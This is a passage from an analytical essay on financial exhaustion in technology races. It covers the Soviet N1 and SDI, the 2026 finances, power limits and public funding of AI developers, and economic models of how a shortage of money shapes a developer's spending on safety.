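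The shortage contributed to a dangerous decision not to test the N1's complete first stage on the ground. The stage had 30 engines because each produced only about 150 tons of thrust, compared with about 690 tons for each main engine of the American Saturn V. The engineers needed to know whether all 30 would work together and what would happen if one or two failed. A ground test would have required an expensive new facility, which the programme never built. The programme fired the upper-stage engines on the ground but tested the complete first stage only by launching it. All four rockets failed before the first stage had finished firing.

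Skipping the ground test saved money but later delayed the programme. On 3 July 1969 the second rocket fell back and destroyed one of the two launch pads. A senior official wrote in his diary that night that the explosion had set the programme back by 12 to 18 months. Korolev's deputy Leonid Voskresensky had resigned in 1964 after a furious argument over skipping the test.

Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of a competitor doing too little testing when money was short. But lack of money may not have been the only cause. The programme was also years behind, and building a test stand would have taken time, so a well-funded team in the same hurry might have skipped the test too.

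The United States won the race by landing on the Moon in July 1969, the breakthrough both sides were competing for, so exhaustion did not decide it. The Soviet government kept paying for the N1 for almost five more years. According to Asif Siddiqi's *Challenge to Apollo*, NASA's history of the Soviet programme, the Communist Party leadership replaced the head of the design bureau, Vasily Mishin, in May 1974 with Valentin Glushko, an engine designer who had long opposed the N1. The defence minister suspended further launches, and Glushko stopped all work on the project in June.

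The decision stunned many engineers, who believed they were close to success. Glushko preferred a new family of rockets with fewer, more powerful engines, and other managers wanted to concentrate on space stations. The government therefore left the race by choice, since it still had money for space but spent it differently.

### Star Wars and the Soviet economy

In March 1983 President Reagan announced a programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles, including space-based weapons. It became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), known as Star Wars. Some historians and former officials believe that it helped to bankrupt the Soviet Union, or that it forced Soviet leaders to give up the arms race before the country went bankrupt.

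The argument has some plausible premises. The CIA estimated that Soviet defence spending was about 14% of gross national product (GNP) in the early 1980s, compared with 7% in the United States. SDI would have opened a new competition in advanced electronics and lasers, where the United States was ahead. Soviet leaders might have concluded that their economy could not support this competition and made concessions to avoid it. They took the programme seriously enough that, at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, they withdrew an offer of large cuts in nuclear weapons when Reagan refused to limit SDI. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, has always felt that the programme played some role in the end of the Soviet Union, according to the introduction to *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*.

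Researchers had difficulty checking what SDI had cost the Soviet Union until Soviet archives became available. *The Strategic Offense Initiative*, in Physics Today, notes that writing on SDI has relied almost entirely on American sources. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017) used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990.

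Kataev's papers show that in July 1985 the Soviet government approved two large packages of research on missile defence and space weapons. Most of the projects in them predated SDI, although the packages looked like an attempt to match it. A space-based laser called Skif, for example, dated from 1976. The defence industry had put its existing projects under a new heading, which probably made it easier to get money for them. Most of the projects never went beyond research on paper, and those that did were among the cheapest. Podvig concludes that the response to SDI was unlikely to have measurably increased the strain on the economy.

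The Soviet Union also found cheaper ways to respond. A commission of scientists and officials concluded that even prototypes of laser and other beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. By 1987 the government had approved plans for missiles that could get past the defences and for weapons to attack American satellites. Most of this work used proven technology and was relatively inexpensive. Once they had these plans, Soviet leaders stopped making arms reductions conditional on limits to SDI.

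Podvig's evidence is stronger on spending than on what Soviet leaders feared. Even if they spent almost nothing on a response, SDI could have made them more willing to negotiate by changing what they expected the arms race to cost. Podvig argues against this too, noting that the Soviet Union did not change its main negotiating positions when it returned to arms talks, and that the cost of military programmes became prominent in internal discussions only around 1988, after the key decisions about SDI. However, one official's papers cannot record all the leaders' private worries.

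A broader version of the claim is that decades of military spending exhausted the Soviet economy, with or without SDI. Here the first difficulty is that nobody knows exactly how much the country spent. Harrison (2003), in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, collected these estimates for 1980:

| Source of estimate | Defence spending as a share of GNP |
|---|---|
| Official Soviet budget at the time | 2.8% |
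| Soviet budget on the basis used in 1989 | 7.9% |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 7.9% |
| Dmitri Steinberg, an independent researcher | 13.1% |
| CIA | 15.2% |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency | 15.5% to 17.3% |

Harrison calls the official figure "a transparent lie". He also presents a Soviet document that puts spending higher than any of these estimates, but he could not establish that it was genuine. The figures still differed in 1989. According to *The Embattled Soviet Economy* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev gave 9%, American intelligence agencies estimated 15% to 17%, and the Committee on the Present Danger, a private American group, estimated 23% to 25%.

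American intelligence estimates of the Soviet military burden changed little during the 1980s, so they don't show a sharp rise caused by SDI. A heavy but steady burden could still have weakened the country. Harrison describes a model in which a state must spend certain minimum amounts on deterring attack, replacing worn-out equipment and keeping its people loyal. If a faster-growing rival keeps increasing its military spending, the state eventually cannot produce enough to cover all three.

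Harrison finds that this model fits the Soviet collapse poorly. In the late 1980s, Gorbachev reduced what the country considered necessary for deterrence to leave more for investment and consumption, but the economy began to collapse in 1990. The model's minimums are rarely sharp limits. Germany tripled its war production between 1941 and 1944, despite heavy bombing and falling living standards, before its economy collapsed in 1945. In theory, a constant defence burden makes people poorer without permanently slowing growth.

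The argument from timing is not conclusive. Harrison quotes two former Soviet defence officials who wrote that military spending peaked only in 1988–89, so any relief may have come too late to help. He thinks the burden must have mattered, but that economists still do not know how. The claim that military spending exhausted the Soviet Union therefore remains unproven, and most of the available evidence is against the narrower claim that SDI bankrupted it.

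### What such cases can prove

Once people know who lost a race, they can easily conclude that the loser's money problems decided it. In October 1990 the satellite broadcasters Sky and BSB were both in financial trouble. If BSB's shareholders had put in another few hundred million pounds and Sky's lenders had lost patience, commentators might now explain that a newspaper company could never have afforded a satellite network. A better test of whether exhaustion decided a race is whether people at the time expected a competitor to run out of money, and whether they based this on its finances rather than its technology.

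Famous examples are also a biased sample. Suppose one competitor is much poorer than the other in each of 40 races, and the poorer one loses 20. If books discuss only those 20, readers will conclude that the poorer side always loses, although it loses half the time. A fair sample would include competitors that nearly ran out of resources but survived, such as Hynix, or Lockheed during the race to build wide-body airliners. It would also include races that both sides abandoned, which few people have reason to write about.

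Technical failure can look like a shortage of money because funders stop paying for projects that don't work. Funding for the Soviet Moon programme rose until about 1964, stayed almost flat until about 1970, rose once more and then declined until 1974, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CP Vick interview*. The decline came after two rockets had exploded and the Americans had landed. The failures probably caused much of the lack of money, though someone who looked only at the last four years might conclude that the lack of money had ended the programme.

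A shortage of money can also cause what looks like a technical failure. Qimonda said it had been unable to make investments it needed to improve productivity. If a firm is left with old equipment and high costs because it lacks money, its products will look uncompetitive, and outsiders may blame its engineers. Flat funding of the Moon programme in the late 1960s may have had a similar effect by making a proper test stand harder to afford.

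The people best placed to know what happened often have an interest in one explanation. Executives of a failed company may prefer to blame lenders or the exchange rate, as executives at Qimonda and Elpida did. Mishin blamed the end of the N1 on a senior party official. The chief scientist of SDI has a reason to believe it helped win the Cold War. Such testimony may still be true, but it needs support from records made before the outcome was known, such as Kataev's papers.

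Comparing firms that faced the same shock is more informative than any single firm's story. Qimonda and Hynix both suffered from the 2008 glut, and Hynix survived after its shareholders gave it more money. But the shareholders may have invested more because Hynix had lower costs or better technology. To separate the effect of funding from the effect of those advantages, a researcher would need cases in which funding disappeared for reasons unrelated to the project, such as the failure of an investor's other businesses.

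## Capital, electricity and public money as limits on AI developers

Outsiders can usually only guess how long a private company's money will last, but they now have somewhat better information about developers of advanced AI. Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and reporters have obtained many of OpenAI's figures. Both firms depend on outside capital, so they are the most likely of the leading developers to be forced out.

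### Anthropic's losses and its cash

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune article on the company's updated accounts, reports an operating loss of $567 million and a net loss of $23.3 billion. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Most of the net loss was not money leaving the company, so dividing the $146.6 billion by the quarterly net loss, which gives about 19 months, is not a valid way to estimate how long the funds would last.

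Accounting charges on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, made up $94 billion of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss in the first nine months of 2026, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Suppose a lender puts in $1 billion and may swap the loan for shares worth $1 billion at the time. If the company's value triples, the shares become worth $3 billion, and the company records a debt of $3 billion and a loss of $2 billion, although it has paid nobody anything. Once the lender takes the shares, the debt disappears, and the existing owners bear the cost by holding a smaller part of the company.

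*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that in the first half of the year Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash and the company spent $482 million on buildings and equipment. That left a cash surplus of about $3.45 billion, although the accounts show a net loss of more than $80 billion for the same six months. A firm with a cash surplus is not drawing down its reserves, so it has no projected date for running out of money.

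Even the operating loss overstates the third quarter's problem, because it includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The other main cause of the loss was the $5 billion Anthropic paid for computing capacity rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under its long contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

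Its long contracts could also leave Anthropic paying for computing capacity it has no customers for. Rijo puts the company's purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion over about two decades, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments outside that total. Tully examined seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of them by value.

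AP reports that $70 billion of the commitments falls due within 12 months. That is about what Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. Some of it will replace what Anthropic already spends on computing. But a firm with such contracts cannot cut its spending quickly if sales are lower than expected.

### What is known about OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still a private company and does not publish quarterly accounts. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to people familiar with its finances cited in The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It burned $8 billion in 2025, and in February it had expected to burn about $25 billion in 2026, according to *OpenAI烧钱速度失控？* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

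OpenAI's most detailed accounts are for 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, gives leaked audited figures of $13.1 billion in revenue, a $20.9 billion operating loss and a $60.4 billion net loss. OpenAI reportedly burned only $8 billion in cash that year, so its losses were a poor guide to its cash use. Nobody outside the company can fully reconcile the losses with the cash burn, though part of the gap will be non-cash costs such as shares given to staff.

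| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $0.6 billion | about $13.5 billion |
| Cash flow | surplus of $3.45 billion in the first half of 2026 | expected burn of $45 billion in 2026 |
| Cash and available credit | $146.6 billion on 30 September | no public figure |
| Computing commitments | $895 billion over about two decades | reportedly $750 billion through 2030 |

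OpenAI's quarterly figures come from Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. The two companies' revenue figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). OpenAI's commitments figure, from Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026), is also second-hand. If it is right, OpenAI has to pay nearly as much as Anthropic in about a quarter of the time.

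OpenAI's cash balance is not public, so outsiders cannot calculate how long its money will last. In March 2026 the company announced that investors had committed $122 billion, although $35 billion of Amazon's share depended on conditions. The full $122 billion, if it arrives, would more than cover the $85 billion in cash that OpenAI expects to burn over 2026 and 2027.

The years from 2028 to 2030 look harder. In July OpenAI told investors it expected to burn $278 billion between 2026 and 2030, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). If that total still holds, about $193 billion of it falls in the last three years, or $64 billion a year.

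These forecasts also assume very fast growth. OpenAI expects revenue to triple from $35 billion in 2026 to about $105 billion in 2027. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that by the end of November OpenAI's revenue had stayed near an annual pace of $50 billion for two months, almost 20% below its internal target. If revenue in 2027 reached only $70 billion and OpenAI spent as planned, it would burn $75 billion instead of $40 billion. Serving fewer customers would reduce its computing costs, but probably not by enough to offset most of the $35 billion shortfall.

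### Whether the fall in AI shares changed the terms of funding

Shares in AI-related companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, dropped 5.5% to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). A month later it was slightly lower.

OpenAI's fundraising terms got worse. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*. It later lowered this to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. By early December it had secured about $11 billion and was giving investors more time. It also postponed its public offering until the first half of 2027.

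OpenAI cut its funding target in October, so the November crash cannot have caused the cut. But AI shares had already fallen that week, and investors were asking whether spending on data centres would pay off, according to the HedgeCo.Net article *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). Since then OpenAI has had troubles of its own, including flat revenue and a cool reception for its latest model, and nobody can cleanly separate their effects from those of investor sentiment.

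The lower valuation means OpenAI has to sell only slightly more of the company to raise the same amount. Raising $20 billion would take 1.6% of the company at $1.25 trillion, compared with 1.4% at $1.4 trillion. OpenAI should worry more that investors did not buy all the shares at the lower price either. Borrowing is no easy substitute, because OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, so lenders charge it more.

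Anthropic went to the same investors two weeks after the crash and raised more than it had planned. The change in mood still hurt its valuation, which was $1.5 trillion rather than the roughly $2 trillion analysts had first expected. But it priced its shares at $83, above its range of $70 to $78, and sold 980 million of them instead of 825 million, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion. SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). Google, Nvidia and five other partners agreed to buy another $26 billion of Anthropic's stock.

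The fall in share prices made investors more selective but did not stop them from investing. This hurts whichever developer looks weakest, because selective investors withhold money from the firm that needs it most.

### How close anyone is to running out

Anthropic is not close to running out of money. With the share sale, it should have had roughly $250 billion in cash and credit by the end of November. Suppose its revenue stayed at $68 billion a year while its computing payments rose to $120 billion and its other cash costs came to $20 billion. It would burn $72 billion a year, and its cash and credit would last about three and a half years. These costs are invented, but they are high compared with the $70 billion of commitments due in the next 12 months.

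Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, writes that in the longer term Anthropic can easily pay for its commitments if its revenue keeps growing quickly, but could struggle to if demand for its products is nearing saturation. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, which is an early sign of pressure.

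The argument that a leading developer is close to running out of money is about OpenAI. The $11 billion it has secured would cover a little over three months of the cash burn it expects in 2027, and the full $20 billion would cover six. Its investors can see that its revenue is stalling and that other investors are reluctant. Their doubts can reinforce each other, as in the earlier example of two investors who each refuse because they expect the other to.

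OpenAI, however, has more than 100 million paying users, and investors still value it at over a trillion dollars. A company like that can usually find a buyer for another 2% stake. It could also cut its burn rate sharply by training fewer or smaller models. That would probably save the company, but it might take OpenAI out of the race.

The firms' suppliers also have reasons to help. Anthropic has committed to spend $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, so if Anthropic collapsed, Google would lose a very large customer as well as an investment. Microsoft received close to half of everything OpenAI spent in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Suppliers like these might accept late payment or lend money rather than let a customer fail. But a slump in AI would hurt the suppliers too, and they might then be unable to rescue anyone.

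Neither firm looks likely to run out of money in 2027. After that, OpenAI depends on revenue it has not yet earned and on investors who have just hesitated. A second bad year for AI shares could plausibly force it out of the most expensive part of the race.

### Google, Meta and the Chinese developers

Google and Meta pay for their AI laboratories with money from their other businesses, mainly advertising. In 2025 Alphabet, Google's parent company, generated about $165 billion in cash from its operations and spent about $91 billion on buildings and equipment. Meta generated about $116 billion and spent about $72 billion. Neither company publishes separate accounts for its AI laboratory, so outsiders cannot tell how much the laboratories alone lose.

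Nothing in these figures could force either laboratory out soon. Its parent company could still choose to end its work, and investors can push for that. In late October 2026, several large technology companies reported or forecast capital spending below analysts' estimates, according to the HedgeCo.Net article. The shortfalls may only reflect construction delays, but a company that was beginning to doubt the returns would also start by spending less than expected.

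Among Chinese developers, Alibaba can pay for its models from its other businesses, as Google does. In February 2025 it announced plans to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud computing and AI over three years. Smaller specialist firms would run out of money much sooner. Beijing-based Zhipu lost about 1.75 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, excluding non-cash items, on revenue of 191 million yuan, according to the prospectus for its Hong Kong share sale. The sale raised roughly 3.9 billion yuan in January 2026, enough to cover a little over a year of losses at that rate. Firms like Zhipu can sell more shares, but they have to persuade investors more often than Anthropic does.

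Chips have been the tighter limit for others in China. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which paid for its research. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but that American bans on exporting advanced chips were. Like the power cap described earlier, a chip shortage slows a developer without using up its cash, so a developer with a patient owner can stay in the race for years, though some distance behind.

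### Developers that have already left

Several well-funded start-ups stopped competing at the frontier in 2024. None of them went bankrupt.

Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in June 2023. In March 2024 it released a model it described as close to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Within two weeks, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff, and paid the company about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. Inflection turned to selling AI services to businesses. It could evidently still improve its models, and no public record shows that it had run out of money, so its exit from the race looks voluntary.

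Adept, which was building AI that could operate software, made a similar deal with Amazon that June. Adept said that under its original plan it would have devoted much of its attention to raising money for its large models. In August the founders of Character.AI, a maker of chatbot companions, left for Google, which paid about $2.7 billion for a licence to the company's technology. Character.AI's interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, later told the Financial Times that training frontier models had become too expensive for even a very large start-up's budget.

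Money therefore shaped at least two of these exits, but neither firm kept competing until its cash ran out. This fits the theory of finite budgets, in which a competitor leaves early if it can see that it will be outspent. The exits were voluntary in the sense used here, though Adept and Character.AI might well have continued with a much larger budget. They also show that a company typically leaves this race by stopping its training of frontier models and selling something cheaper, while a richer company hires its researchers. This makes forced exits hard to spot, because the company's name and products carry on.

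The developer xAI stayed in the race under a new owner. It became part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in early 2026, which gave it access to the money from SpaceX's share sale in June. Anthropic has agreed to buy computing capacity from SpaceX, among other companies, so SpaceX now has a financial interest in the survival of one of xAI's rivals.

### Electricity as a cap on growth

A developer with plenty of money can still be unable to grow, because a large data centre needs as much electricity as a city. In the United States, the first delay is connecting to the grid. At the end of 2023, power plants and batteries with a capacity of nearly 2,600 gigawatts were waiting for permission to connect, about twice the capacity of all the plants then running, according to *Queued Up* (2024) by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Many of these projects will never be built. Those that started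 operating in 2023 had typically applied about five years earlier.

Some AI developers avoid the queue for grid connections by building gas-fired plants next to their data centres, but then they have to wait for turbines. GE Vernova, one of the three main makers of large gas turbines, expected to end 2025 with orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts. It planned to reach an output of 20 gigawatts a year by mid-2026. At that rate, those orders and reservations would take about four years to fill.

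Local opposition adds to the delay. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures that would restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B, a non-profit news organisation. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. A vote can stop a project in one town, but the developer can look for another site. If most towns reject data centres, that search takes longer and costs more.

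When AI shares crashed two days after the votes, one of investors' worries was that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres, according to Reuters's *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). A limit on electricity can therefore reduce a developer's access to capital before any of its data centres runs short of power.

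China has far more room to grow than the United States. It had about 3,350 gigawatts of generating capacity at the end of 2024, about 430 gigawatts more than a year earlier, according to its National Energy Administration. The United States added about 49 gigawatts in 2024, according to its Energy Information Administration. These figures exaggerate China's lead, because most of the new Chinese capacity is solar and wind, which produce much less electricity per gigawatt than gas or nuclear plants. Even so, Chinese developers are more likely to be held back by a shortage of advanced chips, while American developers are more likely to run short of power.

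### When chips are paid for and cannot be powered

An electricity cap drains a developer's cash if the developer has already bought chips on the assumption that power would be ready.

Suppose a developer has $40 billion in cash and expects to burn $10 billion a year, so its cash would last four years. That forecast includes $15 billion a year in sales from a new data centre, whose chips the developer has already paid for. If the grid connection comes a year late, the developer loses $15 billion in sales and saves perhaps $1 billion on electricity, so it burns $24 billion in the first year. The remaining $16 billion lasts another 1.6 years at the original rate, which means the delay has cut the developer's runway from four years to 2.6.

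The delay also uses up part of the chips' useful life. If chips worth $30 billion are competitive for five years, a year in a warehouse wastes about $6 billion of their value. Selling them may not help much, since The Information reported in December 2026 that servers with Nvidia chips were going unsold and rental rates were falling.

Microsoft, one of the largest buyers of chips, has run short of powered buildings to put them in. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that this had replaced the chip shortage as the company's main problem, and that it might have chips in stock that it could not plug in. Microsoft can easily afford to wait, but a start-up that had borrowed to buy its chips would have to make loan payments while they sat unused.

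Who bears the cost of a late connection depends on the contract. A developer that rents finished capacity may lose time but keep its money if the landlord cannot deliver. Anthropic has mostly rented until now, but Tully reports that in some cases it has begun to buy chips itself for data centres that others operate. Chips and other equipment make up about 80% of a data centre's cost, so Anthropic takes on much more of the risk of a late connection when it buys them. It does so because owning capacity should be cheaper than short-term rental, on which a capacity shortage led it to spend $5 billion in one quarter.

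### Public money

If private investors stopped funding AI developers, a government could fund them instead. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government might guarantee some of the borrowing for AI infrastructure, then withdrew the remark. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, replied that there would be no federal bailout, because the country had at least five major developers and others would replace one that failed. That argument makes sense while the others are healthy, but it would be much weaker if a slump threatened several developers at once, or if a Chinese developer were in the lead and its last American rival were about to close.

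The United States could afford a rescue. Its federal deficit in the 2025 fiscal year was about $1.8 trillion, and covering all of OpenAI's expected cash burn for 2026 would have raised it by 2.5%. The obstacle is more likely to be political, as it was for Germany in the naval race before the First World War. Voters who reject data centres in their towns may not want to pay for them through their taxes. However, the government has already bought into one struggling technology company, taking a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025.

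China's central government set up a 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) AI fund in January 2025. This is small beside the American firms' budgets, though local governments and state-owned banks can add to it. The European Union announced in February 2025 that it would put €20 billion into very large AI data centres, less than OpenAI expects to burn in cash in six months. Britain's government spends about £20 billion a year on all research, so matching OpenAI's cash burn in 2026 would take more than its whole research budget. A state of that size trying to develop frontier AI independently would reach its budget limit almost immediately.

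Buying a share of a private developer is much cheaper. Investors from the United Arab Emirates are among those leading OpenAI's unfinished funding round, according to the HedgeCo.Net article, and Gulf investment funds often have state money behind them. These funds can keep a developer in the race longer than commercial investors would, but not indefinitely, because much of that money comes from oil and domestic projects compete for it.

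## Why the risk of running out may weaken or strengthen safety

A developer that may run out of money in a few years still has to decide how much to spend on testing and safeguards. It could cut corners, meaning reduce testing, safeguards or safety research to save time or money. How tempting this is depends on how much an accident would harm the people in charge and how much caution would set them back in the race. Both change as the money runs low, but not always in the same direction.

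### Losses the owners never pay

Limited liability means that a firm's owners cannot lose more than they put in. If the firm does more harm than it can pay for, the victims bear the rest. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how a limited ability to pay affects precautions. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that does $100,000 of damage as if it did only $30,000.

Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of harm, and a firm that spends s billion dollars on safety has an accident with probability 0.2e^(−s). With no safety spending the chance is 20%, and each extra billion cuts it by about 63%. A firm with A billion dollars to lose, up to 100, will minimise

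s + 0.2e^(−s) × A.

The firm keeps spending on safety until another dollar reduces its own expected losses by only a dollar, which happens at s = ln(A/5). With $100 billion to lose, it spends $3.0 billion and the chance of an accident is 1%. With $10 billion to lose, it spends $0.7 billion and the chance is 10%. With less than $5 billion to lose, it spends nothing. The firm with $10 billion to lose spends $2.3 billion less on safety than the richer firm, but this raises the expected harm by $9 billion, and other people bear all of that increase.

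Shavell also found that such firms take on projects they shouldn't. For the firm with $10 billion, safety spending and expected losses total $1.7 billion, so it would start a project worth $3 billion to it even though the expected harm is $10 billion.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, draws on work by Evans and Gilpatric, who pointed out that bankruptcy costs a firm's owners its future profits as well as its current assets. Suppose a firm has $10 billion in assets and expects future profits worth $50 billion. With $60 billion to lose, it spends $2.5 billion on safety, and the chance of an accident is under 2%. If its assets stay the same but it has an 80% chance of running out of money before the profits arrive, it has only $20 billion to lose. It then spends $1.4 billion on safety, and the chance of an accident rises to 5%.

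These figures assume that a firm is liable for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it is liable only if it took too little care, and Shavell showed that this rule can keep fairly poor firms careful. If the law required $3.0 billion of safety spending, any firm with more than about $37 billion to lose would comply, because compliance would free it from liability. But a court would have to judge how much care was enough, which is hard for a new kind of AI system.

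It also matters whether safety requires money or only effort. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that if it requires money, a firm near bankruptcy may take too much care as well as too little. Money the firm spends on precautions is money its victims would otherwise have received after a ruinous accident, so in effect they pay for part of those precautions. In the example, this raises the poorer firm's safety spending only from $0.69 billion to $0.72 billion. Trout notes that the effect matters less when accidents are rarer.

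The strongest reason to doubt that limited liability matters much here is that the leading AI developers are no longer poor. In 2025 Trout thought a $20 billion liability could plausibly bankrupt several start-ups, including Anthropic, but not Google, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. Trout also thought Anthropic might be able to raise more money, and it now has roughly $250 billion in cash and credit, enough to pay for a $20 billion accident but not a $2 trillion one.

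Greater liability doesn't always increase safety spending, even by firms that can pay. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build products on another company's AI model. If the provider becomes liable for accidents, it may pass on the cost in higher access fees. The companies then sell less, which gives them less reason to invest in safety, and this can outweigh the direct effect of the liability.

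### Gambling for resurrection

Debt gives owners a further reason to take risks. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Jensen and Meckling analysed the conflicts between a firm's managers, shareholders and lenders. According to the lecture notes *Agency Models of Capital Structure*, one of their two models shows how borrowing distorts a firm's investment decisions.

Suppose a firm has $10 billion in cash and owes $12 billion next year. If it does nothing, the lenders take the $10 billion and the owners get nothing. It could instead spend all its cash on a project that has a 20% chance of returning $30 billion and otherwise returns nothing. The project returns only $6 billion on average, $4 billion less than it costs. But the owners have a 20% chance of keeping $18 billion after the debt is repaid, an average gain of $3.6 billion, while the lenders lose $7.6 billion on average. Economists call it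 gambling for resurrection when a firm close to failure makes such a bet and others bear most of the loss.

Releasing a powerful model without adequate tests could be a bet of this kind. Lenders can protect themselves by charging more interest or forbidding certain projects in the loan contract, but people harmed in an accident never agreed to any terms. A firm can also arrange its debts to leave victims less. In the model of *Strategic judgment proofing* (2006), an entrepreneur does this with secured loans, which the firm must repay before it compensates victims. For a given amount of borrowing, secured loans encourage more care than other kinds of finance, but the entrepreneur borrows too much and so takes less care.

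AI developers have raised much of their money by selling shares, which weakens this argument. Without the debt, the owners in the example would keep $10 billion by doing nothing and would have no reason to swap it for a bet worth $6 billion. But long contracts for computing can have the same effect as debt, because a firm that cannot meet them may have nothing left for its owners.

Owners also have a reason to avoid risk before their firm nears default. Gilpatric and Butler argue in *Debt Matters* that firms try to limit the expected costs of financial distress even when they are not close to default, and that this can make them either more or less willing to take risks. Gambling for resurrection benefits owners when their shares are nearly worthless. OpenAI's shareholders are far from that position, since investors value the company at over a trillion dollars.

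### What half a year of testing costs

Testing takes time, and a delay hurts a firm more when its money is about to run out. In the earlier example, a firm and its rival each make the discovery at a rate of 0.15 a year, and the rival's money will last longer. By the runway formula, the firm wins 35% of the time if it has four years of money and 13% of the time if it has one.

Suppose the firm stops for half a year to test its system while its burn rate stays the same. If the rival has to stop too, the delay lowers the four-year firm's chance of winning by 2.4 percentage points and the one-year firm's by 6.0 points. If the rival keeps working, their chances fall by 4.8 and 6.5 points.

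The difference is much larger in proportion to each firm's chance of winning. With the rival still working, the four-year firm gives up about a seventh of its chance by doing the tests, and the one-year firm gives up half. Suppose each firm cares only about winning, and skipping the tests might cause an accident that ends its race. The four-year firm will do the tests if the chance of such an accident is above 14%, while the one-year firm will do them only if it is above 50%.

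A pause that applies to both firms does little for the firm with one year of cash, which most needs help, because nearly all of its loss comes from using up half of that cash. The firm with four years of cash loses half as much as it would by pausing alone, because its rival no longer gets a head start.

But testing need not use up that much cash. If the one-year firm could halve its burn rate while it tested, it would lose 3.6 points instead of 6.5. If an investor covered the whole cost of the half year, the firm would lose only 0.9. Some testing can also run alongside other research, where it uses money but adds little delay. The argument is strongest for a firm that cannot cut its spending quickly, such as one with large computing contracts it cannot cancel.

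### A reputation with few years left to use it

A firm that customers trust can charge more or sell more, but only while it survives. *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality* (Maksimovic and Titman, 1991) showed that debt can make it harder for a firm to convince customers that it will keep its quality high.

Suppose a firm can save $1 billion this year by cutting safety work. Its customers will find out, and it will then earn $0.5 billion less in every later year that it survives. If it has a 95% chance of surviving each year, it can expect 19 more years after this one, so the cuts would lose it $9.5 billion in later earnings. If the chance is 50%, it can expect only one more year and would lose $0.5 billion, so the cuts are profitable. The firm stays careful only if its yearly chance of survival is above two in three.

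Customers who understand this may refuse to rely on a struggling supplier unless outsiders have tested its products, so a firm in trouble might need more evidence of safety than a healthy one to make the same sale. Maksimovic and Titman also found that debt can strengthen a firm's commitment to quality if its assets would sell for a high price in liquidation. One possible reason is that an owner without debts could exploit the firm's good name, sell the assets and keep the money, while an indebted owner would have to give it to lenders.

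Concern for reputation encourages developers to protect only what customers can see and care about. Trout argues that competition gives AI developers good reason to reduce frequent faults, such as false answers, because customers will pay for a more reliable product. Preventing a rare catastrophe does not reliably bring the same advantage. A developer short of money might therefore keep improving the reliability its customers notice while cutting research on disasters that have never happened.

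### Long shots from behind

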